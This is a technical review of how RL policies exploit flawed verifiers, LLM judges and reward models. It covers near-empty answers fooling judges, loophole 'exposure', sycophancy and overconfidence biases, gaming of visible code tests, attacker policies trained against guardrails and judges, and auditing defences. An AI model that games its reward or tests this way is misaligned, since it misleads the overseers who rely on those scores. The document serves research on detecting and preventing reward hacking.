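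The paper's Spearman correlations, from 0.71 to 0.96, compare how the different rewards rank the seven simulators and don't measure how well a reward orders a policy's attempts. To test whether a reward that orders attempts better also produces better policies, one would score the same attempts with all three rewards and check whether the reward that ordered them best produced the best policies. Three rewards would still be too few, because two rankings of three items agree perfectly one time in six by chance.

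These studies support choosing which items to rank based on how training uses the score. The order of trajectories matters when a policy maximises total reward, and the order of states within a trajectory matters when the score guides individual steps. The spacing of scores matters in both cases. The policy experiments with LEMUR, Rewarding DINO and TrustRoboReward don't test classification accuracy at a threshold. This field therefore prefers rank correlation because the reward is continuous, not because of evidence that rank correlation predicts better policies.

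## Which scoring errors a trained policy finds

A scorer's average error can change greatly during training because the policy learns to produce more of the outputs that score above its current average, including those that score well by mistake.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is nearly empty. A judge wrongly accepts 63% of these answers and misjudges 2% of all others, so its average error is 2.06%, of which the near-empty answers contribute only 0.06 percentage points. If the policy learns to give near-empty answers 90% of the time, the same judge will be wrong about 57% of its outputs. That shift depends on whether the policy can find the error and increase its reward by exploiting it.

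### Random and repeatable errors

A policy cannot exploit random scoring errors. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones, regardless of what the answers look like. A correct answer then gets an average reward of $1-b$, and a wrong one gets $a$. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, the policy can raise its average reward only by answering correctly more often.

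*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the reward on programming tasks. When the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, the policy's best average score on the unit tests was 0.892. When it accepted 50% of wrong answers and rejected 30% of correct ones, the best score was still 0.864, although such a verifier is right only 60% of the time on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. When both error rates were 50%, so the verdicts carried no information, the best score was 0.781. Each setting used a single random seed, and reporting only peak scores would hide a decline late in training.

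*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that real verifiers also make the same mistakes repeatedly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such errors into a verifier. In one experiment, the verifier accepted every wrong answer that contained a certain word, and training collapsed. When it accepted these answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier, probably because honest answers came to earn a reward more than half the time. An answer with a 50% chance of acceptance would then score below the policy's average.

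### Accurate verifiers that failed in training

Programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution are almost always right when they accept an answer, but they reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as an angle in degrees instead of radians. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that such programs recognised only 86% of correct answers on average. To recover the rest, they had a language model recheck every rejected answer.

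Huang and colleagues first combined the rules with a small off-the-shelf reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO on this combined verifier averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone. The team then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers better. On answers the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

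The policy trained with the improved verifier did worse, with a best average of 55.6. After about 450 iterations its training reward surged, and the reference reward from GPT-4o later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long gibberish. On a second mathematics dataset, it averaged 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rules alone. On science questions it scored 35.9, slightly below the untrained model.

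A classification test could hardly have revealed this exploitation. With the rules included, the verifier that the policy exploited had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3% on stored answers from the main training dataset, compared with 98.6% and 96.8% for the verifier built on the original small model.

The two systems differed by only 0.3 points in precision and 0.5 points in recall, and the one with better recall failed. Higher accuracy did not itself cause the failure, since General-Verifier, which had the highest recall of all the models tested, raised the result on the second mathematics dataset to 60.6.

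Huang and colleagues next tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of meaningless answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned model accepted 30% of the answers that consisted of empty symbols and 11% of the gibberish. But the original small model, which the policy had never exploited, accepted 24% and 21% respectively. The researchers suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find those flaws. xVerify, a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was much harder to fool. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of meaningless answer, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward throughout training.

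Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also began with a failed training run. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly opening phrases with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them even though it was given the correct answer for comparison. The researchers then tested judges with ten near-empty answers, some only punctuation, to questions from five datasets. The table shows the results alongside each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers.

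| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts more than four times as many near-empty answers. Accuracy is still somewhat informative. Across the twelve judges with both figures, its Spearman correlation with resistance to these answers is about 0.56, or 0.40 without two judges that the researchers trained to resist them.

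To train a judge that rejects near-empty answers, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted near-empty answers 0.1% of the time and still scored 94.5% on VerifyBench. None of the ten near-empty answers used in the test appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases. A policy in training might still find a different kind of flaw in the judge.

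A false-positive rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted hardly any meaningless answers, while Zhao and colleagues found it accepted two thirds. The prompt probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues left out the question and told general-purpose judges to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, the judge's acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 87.6% to zero.

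### Exposure

These tests measure what a judge accepts, but a policy can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine the judge's false-positive rate for a pattern with the policy's propensity, meaning how often it produces that pattern before training. For $N$ responses per training step,

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\text{propensity}\times\text{false-positive rate}.$$

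A pattern's exposure is the expected number of responses with that pattern that are rewarded in one step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern with a propensity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 63% has an exposure of 3.2. One with a propensity of 0.3% and a false-positive rate of 90% has an exposure of 0.7. The judge is more likely to wrongly reward the second pattern when it occurs, but the policy collects rewards for the first more than four times as fast.

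The policy in the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds they studied, which included empty symbols, gibberish, false claims of authority and text made to look like a system message.

1. They measured how often each judge accepted one fixed example of each pattern across 471 problems.
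2. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data, and the shares rotated between three versions of the policy so that every pattern had every share once.
3. They drew 4,000 responses from each version for each set of prompts, measured the propensities and recorded the exposures.
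4. They trained the policy for 300 GRPO steps with the judge's yes/no verdict as the only reward.
5. Every ten steps, they checked 200 outputs. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of outputs that followed it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four core runs combined four judges with three versions of the policy and either easy or hard prompts. Nine runs tested the three other judges on hard prompts, and three control runs used a policy with no planted patterns.

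In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a pattern, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The table also gives each measure's AUC for separating exploited from unexploited patterns in the core runs.

| Measure | AUC | First exploited pattern ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| Static accuracy | 0.379 | cannot rank patterns |

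The false-positive rate has a high AUC because it rules out the many patterns that a judge rarely accepts, but it is much less useful for choosing among the dangerous ones. Static accuracy, measured on the policy's ordinary answers, is the same for every pattern under one judge and one set of prompts, so it can only compare judges and prompt sets. Its AUC is below 0.5, meaning that exploitation was somewhat more common where the judge was more accurate. With only four judges, this could be chance, but the individual results show that accuracy can be misleading.

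| Core judge | Static accuracy | Runs with exploitation, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier from the base model in the last row. Each pair of runs with these two judges started from the same policy, so the propensities were identical and only the false-positive rates differed. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. In the main runs, no pattern was exploited at an exposure below 1.92. The base model's highest exposure passed that level in only one of its three runs, which was also the only one with exploitation.

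Lyu and colleagues separated the two factors in six more runs. In each run, they planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, choosing one with a higher propensity and the other with a higher false-positive rate. Two of these runs, both with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as judge, illustrate the design.

| Run | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
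|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes |
| 1 | Bare claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| 2 | Bare claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes |
| 2 | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

The pattern with the higher exposure became dominant in all six runs, although it had the lower false-positive rate in four runs and the lower propensity in the other two.

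Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, the first exploitation came at about step $281/\text{exposure}^{1.03}$, or roughly step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. This would be expected if a pattern took over after being rewarded a fairly fixed number of times, though the number ranged from 234 to 804. In all six two-pattern runs, the first exploitation came within the time window recorded beforehand, but earlier than its centre.

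### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The policy never exploited the judge in runs on easy prompts. The base policy solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In 7 of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in their prompts, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard prompts.

The group-normalised advantage helps to explain the difference. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses to a prompt. The mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, so an accepted response has the advantage

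$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts one of eight responses, that response has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each accepted response has an advantage of 0.54. Early in training, the judges with serious flaws accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

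The judge also rejects an exploit some of the time, which gives it a negative advantage. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage of a pattern is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. For a rate of 63%, this is +1.03 when the judge accepts 21% of all responses, but −0.02 when it accepts 64%. On easy prompts, then, the policy gains nothing from such a pattern because its ordinary answers do just as well. Multiplying this quantity by propensity raised the AUC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources.

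### Patches and later takeovers

Fixing the flaw that a policy would exploit first may only lead it to exploit another. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern throughout training. When they blocked the pattern that had dominated the original run, another took over, and the first exploitation was delayed by only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

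Exposure also describes only the starting policy. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In all six runs where the policy exploited a second pattern, that pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first. A pattern that the policy rarely produces at the start can therefore matter later, provided the policy still produces it sometimes.

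### Planted patterns and yes/no verdicts

The main limitation is that the researchers planted the patterns, so the study shows which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but not how often a policy would discover one unaided. No control run led to exploitation, and the natural exposures were about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first. The study also used one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it.

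Longer training gives a policy more chances to produce rare patterns. Huang and colleagues' policy produced about 3.7 million responses in 450 iterations, compared with 76,800 in an entire run by Lyu and colleagues. A pattern that appears once in 10,000 responses would appear about 370 times in the longer run. This may help explain how that policy found flaws that nobody had planted, although it was also a larger model.

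The results count against static accuracy, but Lyu and colleagues did not test whether Spearman correlation would have done better. With yes/no verdicts and equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, Spearman is close to twice the accuracy minus one. That gives about 0.96 for the fine-tuned judge and 0.87 for its base model, so a rank correlation on the same answers would also have favoured the wrong judge. Changing the statistic doesn't fix this, because the problem is that the test is missing some answers.

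### Repeatable errors in graded scores

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking measure on answers designed to expose flaws. The policy in the study names the features that mattered in an access-control program's decision to allow or block a request. Because the program is simple enough to analyse completely, every explanation has an exact reference reward. The researchers built several flawed scorers and compared how each ranked a set of accurate, incomplete, padded and wrong explanations. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each scorer. The policy's reference reward before training was 0.731.

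| What the scorer rewards | Pairwise accuracy before training | Final score | Final reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact reference reward | 100% | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 79% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 87% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the decision correctly | 50% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two scorers in the middle overrate explanations that name too many features, and the policy learned to pad its answers. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three were enough. The last scorer doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. In 137 of 150 steps, it gave every response in a group the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. The final results of the three flawed scorers differ little compared with the sampling error, but a developer who relied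 on pairwise accuracy would have expected the scorer at 87% to do far better than the one at 50%.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict the type of failure by also measuring whether the scorer is too generous on average and how often its rewards are all the same in a short trial run. The scorer in the second row reduced the reference reward in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the reduction varied too much to predict.

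Reward models trained on human preferences have subtler flaws. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models, including the top scorer on RewardBench 2.

- **Length:** An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones had overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.
- **Confidence:** All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
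- **Agreement with the user:** On questions that a reward model could otherwise answer, it sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Position and style:** Scores also depended on where an answer stood in a list and, more weakly, on how closely the text resembled the writing of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases by finding and removing the corresponding direction in a reward model's internal activations, such as the one that separates long correct answers from short ones. This worked for length, doubt and, in most models, position. Removing the direction for agreement with the user also made the reward models less likely to favor agreement when the user was right. Together, the corrections for length, doubt and position lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the benchmark score is a poor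 indicator of whether a reward model has these biases.

They did not train policies on the reward models, but the calculation for yes/no judges suggests why even a mild bias could matter. For a graded scorer, the average score of outputs that share a habit can replace the false-positive rate. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers sound overconfident and score 0.2 standard deviations higher than the rest for that reason alone. Their average is 0.14 standard deviations above the overall mean, and multiplying by the propensity, 0.3, gives 0.042. A near-empty answer that appears once in 10,000 responses and scores one standard deviation above the mean gives 0.0001. The push towards overconfidence is therefore about 420 times as strong at the start of training.

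## Policies trained as attackers against a score

Developers also deliberately train policies to find flaws. In red-teaming, an attacker policy writes inputs intended to make a target system break its rules, and a scorer classifies each attempt as a success or failure. Developers can also train the attacker against the scorer itself, rewarding it for bad outputs that score well. False positives spoil a red-teaming run because the attacker gets credit for failed attempts, but they are what developers want to collect when the scorer is the target.

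### Grading attempts on a target system

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against the guardrails of financial-services software. Guardrails are filters that check the requests to a language model and its responses. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker made 12 attempts at each of four goals. A scorer gave every attempt a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1, where a low score means the target broke the relevant policy. The attacker's reward was $r=1-c$, and an attempt counted as a break only if $c$ was below 0.25.

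Training attackers on a continuous score and counting their successes with a threshold was already established practice. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) included the continuous output of a moderation classifier, which estimates whether a text is unsafe, in the attacker's reward. They counted an attempt as successful if that output exceeded 0.5.

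Grading helps because successes are rare. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of 12 contains no success 89% of the time. With a yes/no reward, all 12 attempts would then earn 0, and the attacker would learn nothing from them. A graded score still separates a partial answer from a flat refusal. Liu and colleagues compute the advantage within each group of attempts at one goal as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+0.1},$$

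where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose 11 attempts meet a clear refusal ($c=1$) and one draws a partial answer ($c=0.6$). That attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, although it isn't a break.

Without the added 0.1, its advantage would be above 3. The constant stops small and possibly meaningless differences from causing large updates, but it also makes the update depend on the scale of the scores, unlike in ordinary GRPO. A scorer that ranked attempts perfectly but gave them similar scores would train this attacker more slowly.

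The policy update doesn't use the threshold. An attempt with a compliance score of 0.3 gets almost as much reward as one with 0.2, although only the lower score counts as a break, so the attacker can raise its reward through attempts that don't count. The threshold affects training indirectly, because the program gives the attacker less specific goals as counted breaks accumulate. The scorer therefore needs to order and space attempts accurately over the whole scale for the update, and to have a low false-positive rate at the 0.25 threshold for the count.

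### Two kinds of false win

Liu and colleagues describe two ways an attempt can look like a success without being one. In tasks that test a detector of personal information, the attempt must contain a particular value, such as a given name. If the attacker omits or changes that value, a detector that reports nothing hasn't necessarily failed. In other cases, the target refuses or does something undesirable but unrelated to the goal, and the judge wrongly counts this as breaking the intended policy.

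The training program already withholds credit when a direct match does not find the required value. Because a direct match can reject a value that is still recognisable, the researchers compared alternatives on 800 cases written by the attacker. TypeSafe Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, wrongly reported the value as present in 2.5% of the cases where it was absent and missed it in 3.0% of the cases where it was present. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model, made these errors in 3.0% and 3.5% of cases respectively.

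Off-target credit is harder to study because the available labels came from a judge, Opus 4.8, which had scored the recorded attempts. Liu and colleagues measured how well cheaper models reproduced its verdicts, including Laya, a small open model they fine-tuned on about 48,500 of those verdicts.

| Model | AUC | Agreement with Opus | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.974 | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |
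| Laya, before fine-tuning | 0.596 | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Laya, after fine-tuning | 0.971 | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| CLM-8B | 0.746 | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% |

Jev and the fine-tuned Laya have almost the same AUC, but at its fixed threshold Jev misses a third of the breaks that Opus recorded.

Jev's lower agreement is misleading because the two models must have been tested on different mixes of cases. The published precision, recall and agreement imply that breaks made up about 57% of Jev's test cases and 21% of Laya's. On Laya's mix, Jev's error rates would give an agreement of about 92%, the same as Laya's.

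A model can also raise its agreement with Opus by copying Opus's mistakes. The researchers looked for breaks where Opus's explanation suggested that it had credited the wrong thing, and one of them confirmed 274 such cases by hand. Jev rejected 223 of these false wins (81%) and accepted the other 51. It rejects only about 34% of Opus's recorded breaks overall, so its strictness alone doesn't explain the result.

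The 274 cases don't show how common off-target credit is, because the researchers selected them for suspicious explanations. One reviewer checked them, and all the attempts came from one financial-services setting. The study was also entirely offline. Liu and colleagues didn't train an attacker with Jev or Laya as its judge, so they don't know whether either judge would produce a better attacker.

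### When real successes are rare

The share of rewarded attempts that actually succeeded depends on how often attempts succeed as well as on the judge. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge rewards 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, it rewards 90 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 288 rewarded attempts, or 31%, succeeded.

This judge classifies 97.9% of attempts correctly, but only 31% of the attempts it rewards are real successes. With the same error rates, that share would be 83% if 10% of attempts succeeded and 4% if 0.1% did. Detecting every success would raise the share from 31% to 34%. Raising it to 90% would require cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1%.

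By this arithmetic, Jev would be a better reward than the fine-tuned Laya for training an attacker that rarely succeeds. If we take Opus's verdicts as correct, Jev's false-positive rate is about 1% and Laya's is about 5%. If 1% of attempts really succeed, about 40% of the attempts that Jev rewards would be real successes, compared with 13% for Laya, even though the two have nearly identical AUC and Laya has higher recall. Spearman correlation would be awkward here because its maximum depends on the share of attempts that succeed, which training is meant to change.

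The attacker can learn to exploit false wins only if it can repeat them. Suppose all 198 of the judge's mistakes came from one kind of failed attempt that makes up 2.2% of all attempts and that the judge accepts 90% of the time. That kind of failure would earn as much reward per attempt as a real success and occur more than twice as often, so it would have the higher exposure.

Making many attempts at one goal also inflates the results if a single accepted attempt counts as success. With a false-positive rate of 2% and independent errors, 100 failed attempts would produce at least one false success 87% of the time.

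### Comparing a grader with people

To know a judge's error rates, developers need human labels or another trusted check. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared nine automated graders with people. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, and many older graders gave credit for any response that wasn't a refusal, however useless. The StrongREJECT grader uses the formula

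$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1.

Souly and colleagues used 17 jailbreak methods to collect responses from four language models to 60 forbidden requests. Five people rated each of the 1,361 responses, and the median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, became the response's reference score. The table shows six of the graders. Bias is the average amount by which a grader's score exceeds the reference score.

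| Grader | Bias | Mean error, all responses | Mean error, human score above 0 | Spearman, jailbreak methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
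| StrongREJECT, rubric with GPT-4o-mini | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

The mean error over all responses mostly measures how well a grader scores harmless ones. The published averages imply that people gave about 76% of the responses a score of zero. A grader that always returned zero would therefore have a mean error of at most 0.24, lower than that of four of the seven older graders. The moderation service nearly did this, and its mean error on the responses that people rated above zero was 0.761.

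The Spearman correlation compares rankings of jailbreak methods by their average score against one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistakes on single responses partly cancel in these averages, as they did when a scorer ranked 20 language models. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT model has the highest correlation, but GPT-4 Judge was closer to the human scores on responses rated above zero. With only 17 methods, the approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.74 to 0.96. The results don't include a correlation among several responses to the same request, which would be a closer test of a score used to train an attacker.

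### Ordinary samples and the attacker's samples

Souly and colleagues tested their grader on a fixed collection of jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges on responses from a wider search. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four language models and used the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model to find responses scoring above 0.5. People then labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, they considered 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong counts, but its description of the ratings agrees with the counts.)

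The low share of real successes could have occurred even if the grader was as accurate under attack as before. One kind of attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a constant false-positive rate could produce this result if real successes were rare. In the earlier human comparison, this grader gave harmless responses an average score of 0.035, so at most 7% of them can have scored above 0.5. Even a much lower rate would produce many false successes over 10,000 attempts.

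Four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. However, every response in this test had already passed the StrongREJECT threshold, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The result therefore measures the judges' accuracy on difficult cases and is weak evidence of their accuracy on all outputs. An attacker's rewarded attempts are selected in a similar way, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs can still be a misleading guide to its accuracy on those attempts.

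A rank correlation has the same weakness, and selecting outputs by score can lower the correlation on its own. If the score and the reference reward are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.9, their correlation among the top 1% of outputs by score is only 0.54. The scorer's errors are no larger in this group, but the outputs have similar scores, so the same errors disturb their order more.

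An attacker also produces outputs that were rare or absent before. Suppose ordinary outputs have reference rewards from 1 to 5 and a scorer gives each one a score equal to its reward, so the Spearman correlation is 1. An attacker then finds outputs with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 that score 6, 7 and 8, respectively. If it samples these three and the ordinary outputs with rewards of 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is −0.54, even though the scorer still orders each set of three perfectly.

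In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured a change of this kind. They trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then correlated the models' disagreement about each response with a larger reference model's rating of it. The Pearson correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on an attacker's responses. A test on ordinary responses alone would have missed that disagreement was useful for finding bad outputs.

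### Training an attacker against the scorer

Bukharin and colleagues used this signal to probe reward models. They rewarded an attacker for responses that the target reward model rated highly and a second reward model rated poorly. An attack met their strict standard if the target scored the response above its mean for ordinary responses and the second model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below its own mean. The attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. A policy that the researchers trained for too long on the target reward model succeeded 1.3% of the time, so ordinary overoptimisation had revealed very few of these errors.

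This method depends on the second reward model disagreeing with the target. If both share a bias, such as favoring responses that agree with the user, comparing their scores won't reveal it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector on the reward model's internal activations. Its method, ARA, keeps the reward model fixed.

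1. An attacker policy called the Hacker trains with PPO to raise the reward model's score while avoiding detection. A KL penalty keeps its text plausible.
2. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. It learns from responses that people preferred and from selected Hacker outputs.
3. The Auditor trains further when the Hacker evades it. A store of up to 1,000 difficult earlier examples helps it to keep recognising old exploits.
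4. The researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward $R\times A^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring outputs may be good, so ARA chooses the Auditor's negative examples with the score $S=(1-C)\,G$. $G$ is how far the Hacker's output scores above the response people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. If the preferred response scores 3, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's output 7, $G$ is 2. $C$ is higher when the Hacker's output and the preferred response differ from the rejected response in similar directions in the reward model's activations. In this example, an output with $C=0.9$ gets $S=0.2$ and looks like an exaggerated version of a good answer, while one with $C=0.2$ gets $S=1.6$ and is a likely exploit.

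The gate reduces the reward for suspicious outputs without a threshold. On 1,000 high-scoring responses, half of them exploits, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, a response at the Auditor's average for genuine responses keeps 79% of its reward, while one at its average for exploits keeps 4%.

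Multiplying a score by the gate lowers it only if the score is positive, because a negative score would move towards zero and so rise. Adding a constant to every raw score would therefore change the gated rewards, even though it leaves an ordinary group-normalised advantage unchanged.

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three models. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the three tasks. Sycophancy is the share of cases in which the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming is the share in which it exploits the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

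| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
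| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA removed most of the increase in sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. Its correction was less complete on the coding task, where gaming was still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning. On the third task, which concerned answer length, the average grew from 142 tokens to 157 with ARA and to 341 with ordinary PPO.

The Auditor's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.84 on the three tasks. The paper also reports error rates of 6.8% and 8.6% for the gate on sycophancy, but an ROC curve through the point with those error rates has an area of at least 0.85, more than the reported AUC of 0.82. The error rates must therefore come from an easier set of responses. The gate also reorders genuine responses, which error rates don't measure. In the sycophancy task, the Spearman correlation between the raw and gated rewards for these responses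 was 0.58, so about 30% of pairs change places if the scores are normally distributed. The correlation doesn't show whether the new order is better, because it compares the two rewards with each other and not with human judgement.

An Auditor may also miss flaws unlike those its Hacker found. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when they were trained on code gaming and tested on another exploit, or the reverse. Developers would need to know which kinds of exploit to train for, or run the process on a wide range of tasks.

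ARA took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. It needs a fixed reward model whose activations the developers can read, which excludes models available only through a commercial service. It also adds several settings to tune. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the Auditor may miss exploits that move in the same direction as human preferences, and that it can't correct faults in the preference data.

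### Relabelling the attacker's high scores

Relabelling rewarded outputs directly measures how many are real successes. In the example with 1% real successes, 100 randomly chosen attempts would include about three rewarded ones. Labelling 100 rewarded attempts instead would give an estimate near 31% for the share that are real, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses such labels to correct published success rates, multiplying the judge's rate by its precision. Here that gives 2.88% × 31% = 0.9%. The other 0.1% of attempts are real successes that the judge missed, which this kind of labelling can't find.

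The new labels can also be used to train a better reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original training data, each with an ordinary response marked as preferred and an attacker's response marked as rejected. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, and policies could train on the new reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The researchers didn't collect human labels for these pairs, so the method relies on the second reward model correctly identifying bad responses.

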